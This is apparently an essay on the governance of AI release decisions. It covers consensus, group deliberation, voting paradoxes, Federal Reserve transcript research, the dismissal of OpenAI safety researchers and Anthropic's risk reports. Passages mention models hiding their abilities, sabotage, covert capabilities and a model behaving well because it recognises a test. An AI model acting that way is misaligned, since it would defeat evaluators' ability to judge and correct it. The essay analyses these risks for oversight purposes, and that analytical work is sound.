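The best quantitative evidence comes from Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. They compared eight summaries before and after government review and found that all eight grew, by 17% to 53%. They also classified all 886 revisions to the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change. The summary's authors made 598 of these before the approval session began, mostly for clarity, rigour and explanation. The 288 revisions made during the session more often concerned policy relevance or added examples.

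Longer text is not necessarily stronger, because qualifications also add words. The team also knew these revisions at first hand, and one member, Christopher Field, had served in the panel's leadership. Still, the figures suggest that governments do not simply strip out whatever they dislike. The "carbon budget", the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can emit before passing a given temperature, is a good test. *Changing climate change* reports that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions in 2013, and this was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. The chapter's authors had expected resistance and prepared for it. The findings survived, and by Mach and colleagues' count the text on them grew from 145 words to 275.

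Other passages were cut or shortened. The 2014 summary on reducing emissions lost three figures that showed emissions by region or by countries' income, and its section on international cooperation was cut from 677 words to 233. A box about the central aim of the UN climate convention was dropped from that year's synthesis report. All of this material was relevant to the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Some of the authors complained that the summary had become the work of the policymakers it was meant to inform.

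EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* drew on the account of the only media outlet allowed into the 2023 session. It concluded that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, had weakened the summary's message. Some weakening may also happen before governments meet. A former lead author for the panel, who co-wrote *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, suggests that writers who expect repeated rounds of criticism may avoid clear statements.

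Consensus therefore seems to do little damage to most findings, but a lot to the few that affect a participant's immediate interests. A company's safety board would be most exposed to this damage when deciding whether a finished product can launch on time. Coglianese lists imprecision and settling for the lowest common denominator among the typical faults of consensus in American regulation. People with quite different opinions could agree on wording such as "cannot rule out".

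Even an approved text may not commit those who approved it. The United States approved the panel's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, but had a statement added to the minutes that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings.

### What discussion does to information

Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985) that groups can overlook facts their own members know. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president, one of whom had the most good qualities. When every student read everything about the candidates, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In another version, each student saw only some of the best candidate's good points, while everyone saw the good points of a weaker rival. Each group still had all the information between them, but only 24% of the groups chose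 the best candidate, about the same share as had preferred that candidate before the discussion.

Groups talk mostly about what everyone already knows. A fact that four people have read has four chances of coming up, and the others can confirm it when it does. The students also arrived with a preference, which they defended. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Li Lu and colleagues, 2012) combined 65 studies of this kind and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all the information. A company's board runs the same risk. Its members have all read the capabilities report, so they will discuss it, while the one engineer who watched a safeguard fail last week may not bring that up.

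Discussion also tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans. In *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman had about 3,000 people judge lawsuits, first alone and then in mock juries of six. When the jurors individually favoured a severe punishment, the jury usually chose a more severe one than its typical member had, and when they favoured a mild punishment, it usually chose a milder one. Deliberation also raised awards of money. In 27% of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as the highest amount any member had suggested beforehand. A board that is mildly reassured by a model's test results will therefore tend to become more confident as it talks, and a mildly worried board more worried. This bias can work for or against release, but leadership appoints these boards and can influence which way they lean at the start.

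Rank also affects whose answer a group adopts. E. Paul Torrance (1954) gave three-man American bomber crews a puzzle about the profit from buying and selling a horse. Crews adopted the right answer more than nine times in ten when the pilot, who was in command, had it, but only about six times in ten when the gunner, the most junior member, had it. Someone who merely suspects that a model is hiding its abilities has a harder case to make to a superior than the gunner did, because the gunner could prove his answer.

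### Written estimates and the Delphi method

One remedy is to collect opinions in writing before anyone speaks. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed early in the Cold War. Experts answer a question separately, a coordinator sends everyone the anonymous answers and often the reasons, and the experts revise their estimates. The process repeats for several rounds. Anonymity keeps people's rank from influencing the answers and lets experts change their minds without embarrassment.

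In an early trial, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their final ones from 167 to 360. The experts had converged, but nobody could check whether the new estimates were right, and people can converge because they are tired of being the outlier.

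Later researchers tested Delphi on questions with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed these experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. These counts do not measure the size of the gains, which may be small. Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong (2011) had 227 people estimate the answers to ten factual questions using various methods. Delphi was more accurate than face-to-face meetings on two questions and about as accurate on the other eight. Overall, the methods did not differ significantly.

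Discussion can also improve estimates. David Gustafson and colleagues (1973) found that groups did best when members wrote estimates, talked, and then wrote new ones, while groups that only exchanged written estimates did worst. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) tested a similar sequence on a crowd of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires. People first answered questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and then discussed some of them in groups of five. The average of just four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of initial answers.

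None of these estimation tasks gave a vital fact to only one member, so we learn little from them about how to get members to share such facts. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) studied that problem with 135 groups of three. Groups whose members all arrived with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best answer. Groups that disagreed at the outset did better, even when none of their members had been right. Disagreement makes people ask for reasons, which brings out the missing facts. A chair who collects written opinions first can see where the members disagree and start there. Asking each member for one relevant fact that the others probably do not know would also help.

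### One person decides

In most of the decision rules that AI companies publish, a group advises and one executive, or a small number of them, decides. The most common argument for this arrangement is that it is faster. Krick notes that unanimity is slow and favours the status quo, whereas an executive can decide before everyone agrees. Responsibility can also be clearer, because when a board decides together, each member can blame the others. And no single member can block a decision to win a concession on something else.

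Speed is a good reason to let one person decide, but mainly when the decision is to restrict a model. OpenAI was right to lock Astra down at once in August 2026 without waiting for a committee to agree. Releases are rarely that urgent, except when defenders need a tool against an attack already under way. A company could therefore let its chief executive restrict a model alone but require the board's agreement to release one. This would keep nearly all the useful speed and give the advisers the power to block releases, which SAG lacks.

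Clear responsibility does little good if the public cannot see who decided, as with Astra's release. The Harvard Negotiation and Mediation Clinical Program's *Knowing and Navigating Decision Rules* lists hidden decision-making and the loss of other people's ideas among the weaknesses of decision by a chair.

A more serious objection is that the company's incentives may differ from the public's interest. The 1% threshold for holding back a model came from a cost ratio of 99, which counts harm to everyone. Suppose the company would bear the full cost of a delay but only a tenth of the harm from a disaster, since most of the victims would be strangers. Its own threshold would then be about 9% (1 / (9.9 + 1)), and an executive who thinks the danger is 5% would release the model even if he had read the evidence correctly. The rule therefore relies on executives caring about harm to strangers,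 as many do.

Executives also choose their advisers. OpenAI says SAG should provide "a diversity of perspectives", but an adviser who wants the leadership to reappoint her has some reason to agree with them. Executives may also give too little weight to advice that is honest and independent. In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011), Kelly See and colleagues found that people with more power were more confident, took less advice and made less accurate judgements as a result.

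*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies set up a dedicated board to supervise how their own staff use advanced models, and a separate team to support it. The board would cover models that the public never sees, where the people deciding face the least outside pressure. How much it would help depends on whether it had the power to block a proposed use.

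### Groups against individuals

Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, and John Morgan compared decision rules in *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005). Princeton students made the same kinds of decisions alone and in groups of five, which decided sometimes by majority and sometimes by unanimity. In one task, a computer drew balls from an urn that began with equal numbers of red and blue. At some unannounced point the mix changed to 70% of one colour. The students had to say which colour, and they lost points for mistakes and for delay. In the other task, they set interest rates in a simulated economy. They started each quarter with 100 points and lost 10 for every percentage point by which inflation differed from 2% or unemployment differed from 5%. They also lost 10 points each time they changed the interest rate.

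The groups scored roughly 3% to 4% higher than individuals. They were not significantly slower, and groups that needed unanimity were not significantly slower than those that decided by majority. This only partly weakens the argument that one person should decide because committees are slow, since Blinder and Morgan measured delay in balls drawn and simulated quarters, not in time spent on discussion. The groups did not demand more evidence before they acted, which is the more relevant finding for AI boards.

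In *Committees Versus Individuals* (2005), Clare Lombardelli, James Proudman and James Talbot of the Bank of England ran a similar interest-rate game with London School of Economics students in groups of five. Committees again did better than individuals. Part of the gain came from voting itself, because a majority vote discards the most extreme choices. The researchers thought the rest came from members learning from each other's choices. Letting members talk added little. This fits the research on written estimates, in which much of the benefit also came from exchanging judgements.

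In a later experiment, *Leadership in Groups* (2008), Blinder and Morgan gave some groups a designated leader. Those groups did no better than groups without one. Groups of eight did very slightly better than groups of four.

The gains might not be the same size on an AI board. The students all wanted the same thing, learned their score within minutes and could practise many times, whereas members of an AI board may have conflicting interests and may never find out whether they were right. OpenAI's chief executive can also overrule everyone else, which the leaders in the 2008 experiment could not do. Still, the results don't support the idea that one good judge outperforms a group. An executive would get most of the benefit of a committee by usually following a well-run panel, but would lose much of that benefit by overruling it often.

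*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, sets out options for AI companies making such choices. On decisions, it concentrates on voting and the details a company would have to settle, such as the size of the majority and how many members must take part. It gives equal importance to whether the board's decisions bind the company. A binding decision can stop a dangerous release that management wants, but a company will be more reluctant to create a board with that power, and such a board can also make serious mistakes. One compromise would be to make decisions binding only for models above the highest capability threshold, where a mistaken release would do the most harm and the board would have few enough cases to study each one properly.

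## Recording reasons and naming the people who gave them

A board's record of its decision may name nobody or quote every member. Outsiders who see only the finding can't tell whether the board was unanimous or split four to three, and they can't learn over time which members judge well. But members who know that the public will read their words may choose those words to protect their reputations.

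### From an unsigned finding to a transcript

| Form of record | What outsiders learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned finding | The result, perhaps with the organisation's reasons | OpenAI's finding in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
| Vote count without names | How divided the members were | The 8 to 4 vote of Axon's ethics board |
| Anonymous dissent | Why some members disagreed | The International AI Safety Report, and the minority views in rulings of Meta's Oversight Board |
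| Named votes | Who took which side | The US Federal Reserve's votes on interest rates |
| Named reasons | Why each member took that side | The Bank of England's minutes since November 2025 |
| Delayed transcript | Nearly everything that members said, years later | The Federal Reserve's transcripts, after five years |

The table is ordered from least to most attribution, but a fuller record is not always more useful. A transcript published after five years comes too late to affect the release of an AI model. Organisations can combine several forms, as the Federal Reserve does by publishing votes soon after a meeting and transcripts much later.

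AI companies mostly stay in the first row. None of their determinations described so far included a named vote or dissent. For Astra's safeguards, OpenAI credited the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and leadership but named no individuals. The public learned the name of SAG's chair in 2025, Sandhini Agarwal, from a news report on staff changes, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Saachi Jain explained why GPT-6.1 Astra was held back, but no one was named as having made that decision.

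Anthropic reveals slightly more. Its policy assigns the decision to two officers, so a reader can infer who was responsible if the company followed its policy. Its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 reported a count, none out of 16, without names, and the company disclosed that some participants had first answered differently. That is close to anonymous dissent, although no dissent remained by the time Anthropic published. Outside reviewers sign their reports, so they reveal more about who made a judgment than the companies they review.

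Companies have some reason not to name board members. People who publicly approve a dangerous model may face harassment, and spies would like to know who has read the most sensitive test results. A company could avoid both problems by giving each member a permanent pseudonym. Outsiders could then see, for example, that "Member 4" had objected to three releases in a row, and later check whether those objections were right.

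### Reasons that do not support the finding

Publishing "the board's reasons" sounds simpler than naming individuals, but a board may not have a coherent set of reasons to publish. Suppose that three members should clear a model only if the tests are valid and the safeguards hold. They vote as follows:

| | Are the tests valid? | Do the safeguards hold? | Clear the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
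| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. If the board published the majority's answer to each question, it would declare the tests valid and the safeguards sound but refuse to clear the model. The company's product team could fairly reply that, by the board's own reasons, the model should be released.

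Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give a more extreme example. Three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a device meant to protect them from electrocution. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though each premise has majority support.

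List and Pettit proved that this is not a peculiarity of majority voting. They looked for a procedure that would meet three conditions:

- It works for every combination of opinions that consistent members might hold.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It treats all propositions alike, so the same pattern of support always leads to the same result.

No such procedure can guarantee that the group will answer every question, never contradict itself, and accept whatever follows from its answers.

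The safety board example proves this for three members. Exactly two of them support each of these statements: "the tests are valid", "the safeguards hold", and "it is false that both are true". Because the statements have equal support, the procedure must accept all three or reject all three. The board contradicts itself if it accepts them, and if it rejects them, it must hold that both premises are true while accepting neither. Similar combinations of opinion are possible on larger boards.

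A board can avoid the problem only by giving something up. It can let one person decide, which sacrifices equal weight among members but guarantees a coherent set of reasons if that person is coherent. This favours the strong chair at OpenAI. The board can also hope that its members' opinions follow a single pattern. If members differ only in how cautious they are about everything, the majority's answers will match those of the member with the median level of caution, and they will be consistent. The paradox arises when experts doubt different things, for example when a virologist distrusts the tests and a security engineer distrusts the safeguards. Companies appoint people from different fields precisely because they will have different doubts.

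A board can also require a larger majority. If it votes on three questions and accepts only answers that get more than two thirds of the votes, the accepted answers can't contradict each other, because at least one member must agree with all of them. But the board may then have no answer on whether to clear the model.

### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

The remaining option is to give some questions priority. A board can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results, or it can vote only on the conclusion. In the example, the board clears the model if it votes on the premises and holds it back if it votes only on the conclusion.

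Suppose a board of seven members decides by simple majority, each member independently judges each of two premises correctly 70% of the time, and an unsafe model fails exactly one premise. If the board votes on each premise separately, it clears 76% of safe models and 11% of unsafe ones. If it votes on the conclusion, it clears 48% of safe models and 4% of unsafe ones, because a member supports clearance only if she accepts both premises. If the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, voting on the conclusion is better when a wrong clearance is more than about four times as bad as a wrong refusal.

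When a board votes on each premise, its published reasons always support its finding. The board can recover most of the lost caution by requiring five votes out of seven on each premise. It would then clear 42% of safe models and about 2% of unsafe ones. This seems the better choice for a board that has to justify itself to a regulator.

However, someone has to choose the premises. List and Pettit point out that people disagree about which propositions are basic, so "one individual's conclusion may be another's premise". An experienced tester may be more certain that a model is dangerous than that any particular test is invalid, and infer that something in the argument for safety must be wrong. In a vote on premises, the tester can't record that judgement. The staff who draft the list also gain influence, since they could leave out the premise most likely to fail. If the board published each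 member's answer to every question, with or without names, readers could at least see when the reasons and the finding came from different majorities.

### What exposure does to experts

Economists have studied committees whose members want both to decide well and to look competent. These members have more reason to prepare when outsiders can see what each of them contributed, so exposure can improve their work. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, call this effect discipline and weigh it against the ways exposure distorts what people say.

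Members who are unsure of their own ability tend to conform, since being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong with everyone else. But in a model Gilat Levy published in 2007, transparency leads members who know how good they are to take contrarian positions more often. David Stasavage showed that representatives who debate in public may try to appear loyal by proposing whatever the people they represent want most. On a company's board, the heads of product and security might both do this.

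Secrecy also distorts decisions. In *On Committees of Experts*, Visser and Swank (2007) showed that experts who care about their reputations present a united front and are too drawn to unconventional decisions. They hide disagreement because it suggests that some of them are not competent, since competent people who study the same question should usually see the same thing.

In *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) worked through an example of a committee whose three members initially doubt that a policy should change. A competent member always reads the new evidence correctly, a less competent one is right only half the time, and nobody knows who is which. In one case, the committee should make the change only if all three read the evidence as favourable. The public therefore infers from a change that all three agreed, and from no change that they may have disagreed.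 By the paper's formulas, if the public initially gives each member a 50% chance of being competent, that figure rises to 64% after a change and falls to 46% after no change. A committee with only two favourable readings is therefore tempted to make the change anyway.

Wanting to look bold would make an AI board more cautious when everyone expects a release, because holding the model back is then the unconventional decision, and less cautious when everyone expects a delay.

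Publishing the discussion removes the temptation, because outsiders can see the disagreement. But members can then settle the matter beforehand, in what Swank and colleagues call a pre-meeting, and present a united view at the formal meeting. If some members miss the pre-meeting, the committee decides with less information than it would have had if the formal discussion had been private. A company's board could easily start doing this, since its members work together every day.

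In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2018), Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes tested a related model in the laboratory. Groups used their members' information less well, both in discussion and in the vote, when outsiders could observe them, though participants shared more of what they knew than the theory predicted.

### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The best evidence from a real committee comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the Federal Reserve body that sets American interest rates. Nineteen officials attend its meetings and 12 of them vote. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes no longer existed. In October 1993, while the Fed was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year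 delay, and later extended the policy to future meetings. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought they were speaking privately with what they said when they expected publication.

Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, had warned Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The votes the Fed already published showed only some of the disagreement. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, coded what members said at meetings from 1989 to 1997. According to her later correction, voters spoke against Greenspan's interest-rate proposal 11.8% of the time (the original article gave 28%), whereas only 7.5% of official votes were dissents.

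Meade suggests several reasons why members spoke against a proposal and then voted for it. Their disagreement may have been too small to justify a formal dissent. They may have thought many dissents would weaken the institution, or that they should support a chair who had to defend the decision before Congress. Some may have spoken mainly to influence the next meeting. Most of these reasons would also apply to an AI company's board, so named votes alone would probably understate members' doubts there too.

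Members without a vote disagreed with Greenspan more often, 19.3% of the time. The non-voters all ran regional banks, while governors in Washington held more than half of the voting seats, so the two groups may have had different opinions. The higher rate therefore doesn't establish that people speak more freely when they don't have to cast a recorded vote.

#### Less disagreement, fewer questions

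In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) used the same meetings to test the effect of publication. After 1993, members were less likely to speak against Greenspan's proposals, even after allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. Their votes did not change. Meade and Stasavage point out that this is what one would expect if publication was the cause, because the votes were already public.

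Hansen and colleagues measured the change in more detail, comparing the four years before the discovery with the four years after. They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members presented prepared views of the economy. In the second, members responded to Greenspan's proposal on interest rates. The researchers also compared newcomers with colleagues who had 20 more years of experience at the Fed, because newcomers have more need to build a reputation.

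| Measure, per member | Change after 1993 | Additional change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the policy discussion | +30% | No clear difference |
| Statements in the policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions in the policy discussion | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers mentioned in the policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Numbers mentioned in the economic discussion | +53% | +48% |

Members spoke less often but for longer, with more data and less back-and-forth. These overall changes may partly have other causes. For example, the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed short interruptions. The comparison with newcomers is more convincing because editing should have affected everyone about equally.

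Newcomers showed signs of both discipline and conformity. In the economic discussion they brought more data and a wider range of topics. In the policy discussion they kept to a narrower agenda, and their estimated probability of voicing no dissent from Greenspan's proposal rose by about 3.5% relative to veterans'. To judge the net effect, Hansen and colleagues estimated how far other members later took up each speaker's topics. Newcomers' influence within a meeting rose by about 2% to 7%, depending on the method. The researchers concluded that discipline was at least as important as conformity. That is plausible, but people also take up a topic to disagree about it, and more influence on a discussion does not necessarily lead to a better decision.

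Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, studied transcripts from 1978 to 2007 and found that publishing them had no significant effect on reasoned argument once they allowed for leadership and other factors. The share of sentences containing words typical of reasoned argument rose from 14.3% before publication to 18.6% afterwards, but most of the shift dated from Greenspan's arrival in 1987. Gardner and Woolley also described the fall in disagreement reported by Meade and Stasavage as small, and noted that newer members were more moderate and that Greenspan may have sought more agreement.

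These findings can be reconciled, because a member who reads out a prepared speech can use plenty of words of reasoning without asking any questions. Publication probably turned debate into a series of well-argued statements. None of these studies shows whether the Fed set interest rates better or worse as a result.

Fewer questions in meetings should worry an AI company more than a central bank. Members of the FOMC see much the same public statistics, and the economist Yuriy Gorodnichenko finds that they disagree mainly because they have different beliefs about how monetary policy works. On an AI board, one member may know a fact that the others can learn only by asking.

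### Frankfurt and London

The European Central Bank (ECB) protects its members' anonymity far more than the Fed does. Until 2015 it published no minutes, and it planned to keep them confidential for 30 years. It now publishes an account some weeks after each meeting, but attributes the arguments only to "members" or "some members". The usual defence is that the ECB's council includes the heads of national central banks, who are supposed to decide for the euro area as a whole. If the accounts named them, politicians at home could punish those who had ignored national interests. The same argument applies to the EU's scientific panel on AI, where governments pressed for national quotas. It also applies to some extent inside a company, where a member's boss may have strong views on a release date.

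The Bank of England's minutes have long recorded how each member voted, and its members have dissented more often than those at the Fed. Meade gives an average dissent rate of 17% over a period starting in mid-1998. On 6 November 2025, according to Reuters, the Bank set out its policymakers' individual views for the first time. Each of the nine members had a named paragraph in the minutes explaining their vote. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey (2025), presented the change in *Opening Remarks* as part of the Bank's response to a review by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Fed.

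The first set of paragraphs shows why names are useful. The committee had voted 5 to 4 to keep its interest rate at 4%. According to the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025), four of the five members in the majority were worried that inflation would persist. The fifth, Bailey, thought the risks had become more balanced and wanted to wait for more evidence. The worry about inflation was therefore a minority view on the nine-member committee. Readers could also see that a few months of good data might change Bailey's vote, and with it the decision. An unsigned statement of the majority's reasons could easily have hidden both points.

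The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Market Participants Group meeting* (2025) describe financial firms' reaction to the whole package, including the new format, as largely positive. But these firms profit from knowing how each member thinks, so their approval is not evidence that the committee now decides better. Money and Banking's *Warsh's communications dilemma* reports that Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, wants its members to stop signalling their intentions between meetings, because the many voices add noise. He objects mainly to speeches and forecasts outside the meetings, and a single written statement attached to a decision would add much less noise.

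The Bank of England's minutes summarise the discussion without attributing arguments to individuals, then list each member's vote and reasons by name. The Bank publishes transcripts after eight years. This fits the evidence from the Fed well. Publicity seems to improve what people prepare in advance and inhibit what they say spontaneously, so a board should publish the written opinions and keep the conversation private. An AI company could do the same for each major release, removing technical details that would help an attacker. Board members could write their reasons in a day, and the company would mainly lose the ability to present a divided board as united.

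### The dismissals at OpenAI

A board also depends on the staff who run the tests and draft the reports to speak frankly. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had worked on the same investigation and on an effort to get AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

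Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to SAG, the Safety and Security Committee and another oversight body. They wrote that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but the department failed to do so. She had accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press.

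Korbak also wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. His post appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Both men believed OpenAI had really dismissed them over their work on safety.

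OpenAI's research leaders rejected this in a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it forgave mistakes made in good faith. They praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas, agreed that the industry should keep models monitorable, and said that OpenAI was still committed to bringing in outside assessors. They gave no further details, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and they did not expect a public exchange to resolve anything.

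Both accounts could be partly true. People can break a rule on confidential information while doing valuable safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against its critics. Outsiders can't judge this case because neither the details of the breach nor OpenAI's treatment of similar breaches by other employees is public. The researchers' earlier posts can support either side. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes a post in which Korbak was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. This suggests that the company had tolerated open criticism. But it then dismissed three prominent critics at once, so their colleagues could reasonably wonder why.

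Even if OpenAI was entirely right to dismiss the three, the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking, because they don't know what the three did wrong. A tester who is unsure whether she may discuss a worrying result with METR will probably keep quiet. The researchers therefore asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could provide these without discussing anyone's personnel file, and they would be at least as valuable as a promise that staff may speak freely. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR, but in November the company announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

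### Protected channels for dissent

Employees need a way to object that does not depend on their managers' goodwill. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company. It also cited a Washington Post report that the inquiry into Sam Altman's conduct, after the board's failed attempt to remove him in 2023, gave employees no confidential way to share information with investigators. OpenAI later released former staff from agreements not to criticise it.

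Anthropic's 2025 policy promised staff a channel for anonymously telling the Responsible Scaling Officer about possible breaches, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board of directors for complaints about the officer. These provisions are sensible, but anonymity offers less protection in a specialised field, because if only four people ran a test, a complaint about it has only four possible authors.

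California's SB 53 gives some of these protections legal force. It bars AI developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and share the reports with directors and officers at least quarterly. But the protection against retaliation covers only reports to the authorities, the employee's own managers and colleagues with the power to investigate. This part of the law would not protect a researcher who took a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR without permission, even if METR understood the problem better than any public official.

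Channels for reporting misconduct are also a poor fit for ordinary disagreements about evidence, because an engineer who thinks a test was too easy is not accusing anyone of breaking a rule. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure for such cases, called a differing professional opinion. An employee objects in writing to a technical decision, and a small panel examines the objection. One panel member is chosen from names the employee proposes. A senior manager then decides and explains the decision in writing, and the employee can appeal.

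An AI company could adapt this procedure for its releases, with a deadline of days instead of the months a nuclear case may take. The file that decision-makers read would include the employee's objection and a written answer to it. At OpenAI, the file could also go to the Safety and Security Committee before its final review.

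## What is published and how outsiders check it

The public sees only part of the file behind a safety determination, and the company that wrote the file decides which part. In 2026 outside reviewers began reading more of these files, and some gained the right to tell the public that something was missing.

### From the internal file to the public page

Most published determinations appear in system cards or risk reports. A system card is published with a model and describes the tests run on the model and the findings based on them. A risk report covers a company's models together as of a certain date, including unreleased ones.

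OpenAI publishes its safety findings mainly in system cards. In its *Preparedness Framework* it promised to publish, for major releases, the scope of its tests, the results in each area it tracks and its reasoning for the decision. It may summarise or redact this material to protect safety or its intellectual property. Its promise about outsiders' findings is weaker. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it reports them in system cards where possible and relevant.

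Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one, so the finding is only as reliable as the earlier judgement about that stronger model. The card opens with a dated list of corrections. The only entry, from six days after publication, changes "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Such corrections can change what a test result means, so it helps readers to know which version they are reading.

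Anthropic's policy also calls for a risk report every three to six months. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these reports should set out threats, evidence, safeguards and reviews of past decisions, and the company will "work towards a practice of" seeking full public review by outsiders.

In the 2025 pilot for these reports, Anthropic staff finished the main draft on 20 August, sent it to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to METR, and edited it in response. Anthropic removed text that would help people misuse models, and text that it judged would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". It showed both reviewers everything it had removed and asked whether the cuts were appropriate, but they could only comment.

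METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* used non-public evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the February 2026 report. For a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

Reports also change after publication. METR reviewed two versions of the sabotage report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public text to end up closer to the second. For the section on automated research, METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, and recommended the original, which judged the text as METR had first received it. This is good practice because, if only the later versions survived, readers would see a company and its reviewer in near agreement and could not tell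 what the company had got wrong. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. If this was the survey of 16 people described earlier, that answer was about 6% of the sample.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August runs to 186 pages and covers three dangers: misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section has the most formal argument, a chain of eight numbered claims:

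1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to act without anyone noticing.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive, meaning not confined to particular situations, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that depends on context is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
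6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The company has considered the threats sufficiently.
8. The risk that someone deliberately engineers misalignment is low.

Because the claims are numbered, a critic can dispute one without disputing the rest. The sixth claim is the weakest, because Anthropic is only fairly confident that it could contain a model that was thoroughly misaligned without anyone knowing. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third claim, that no such misalignment exists.

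Anthropic gives four reasons for the third claim. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models and given its alignment tests, and "somewhat unlikely" given its experiments with deliberately harmful training and given how it trained these models. None of the four alone makes misalignment "very unlikely". If each reason cuts the odds of misalignment to a third and they are independent, together they cut the odds 81-fold. But if one flaw undermines them all, the four together lower the odds little more than one would. Some overlap is likely, because Anthropic presumably judged its earlier models with similar tests. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test would therefore weaken both the test results and the experience with earlier models as evidence.

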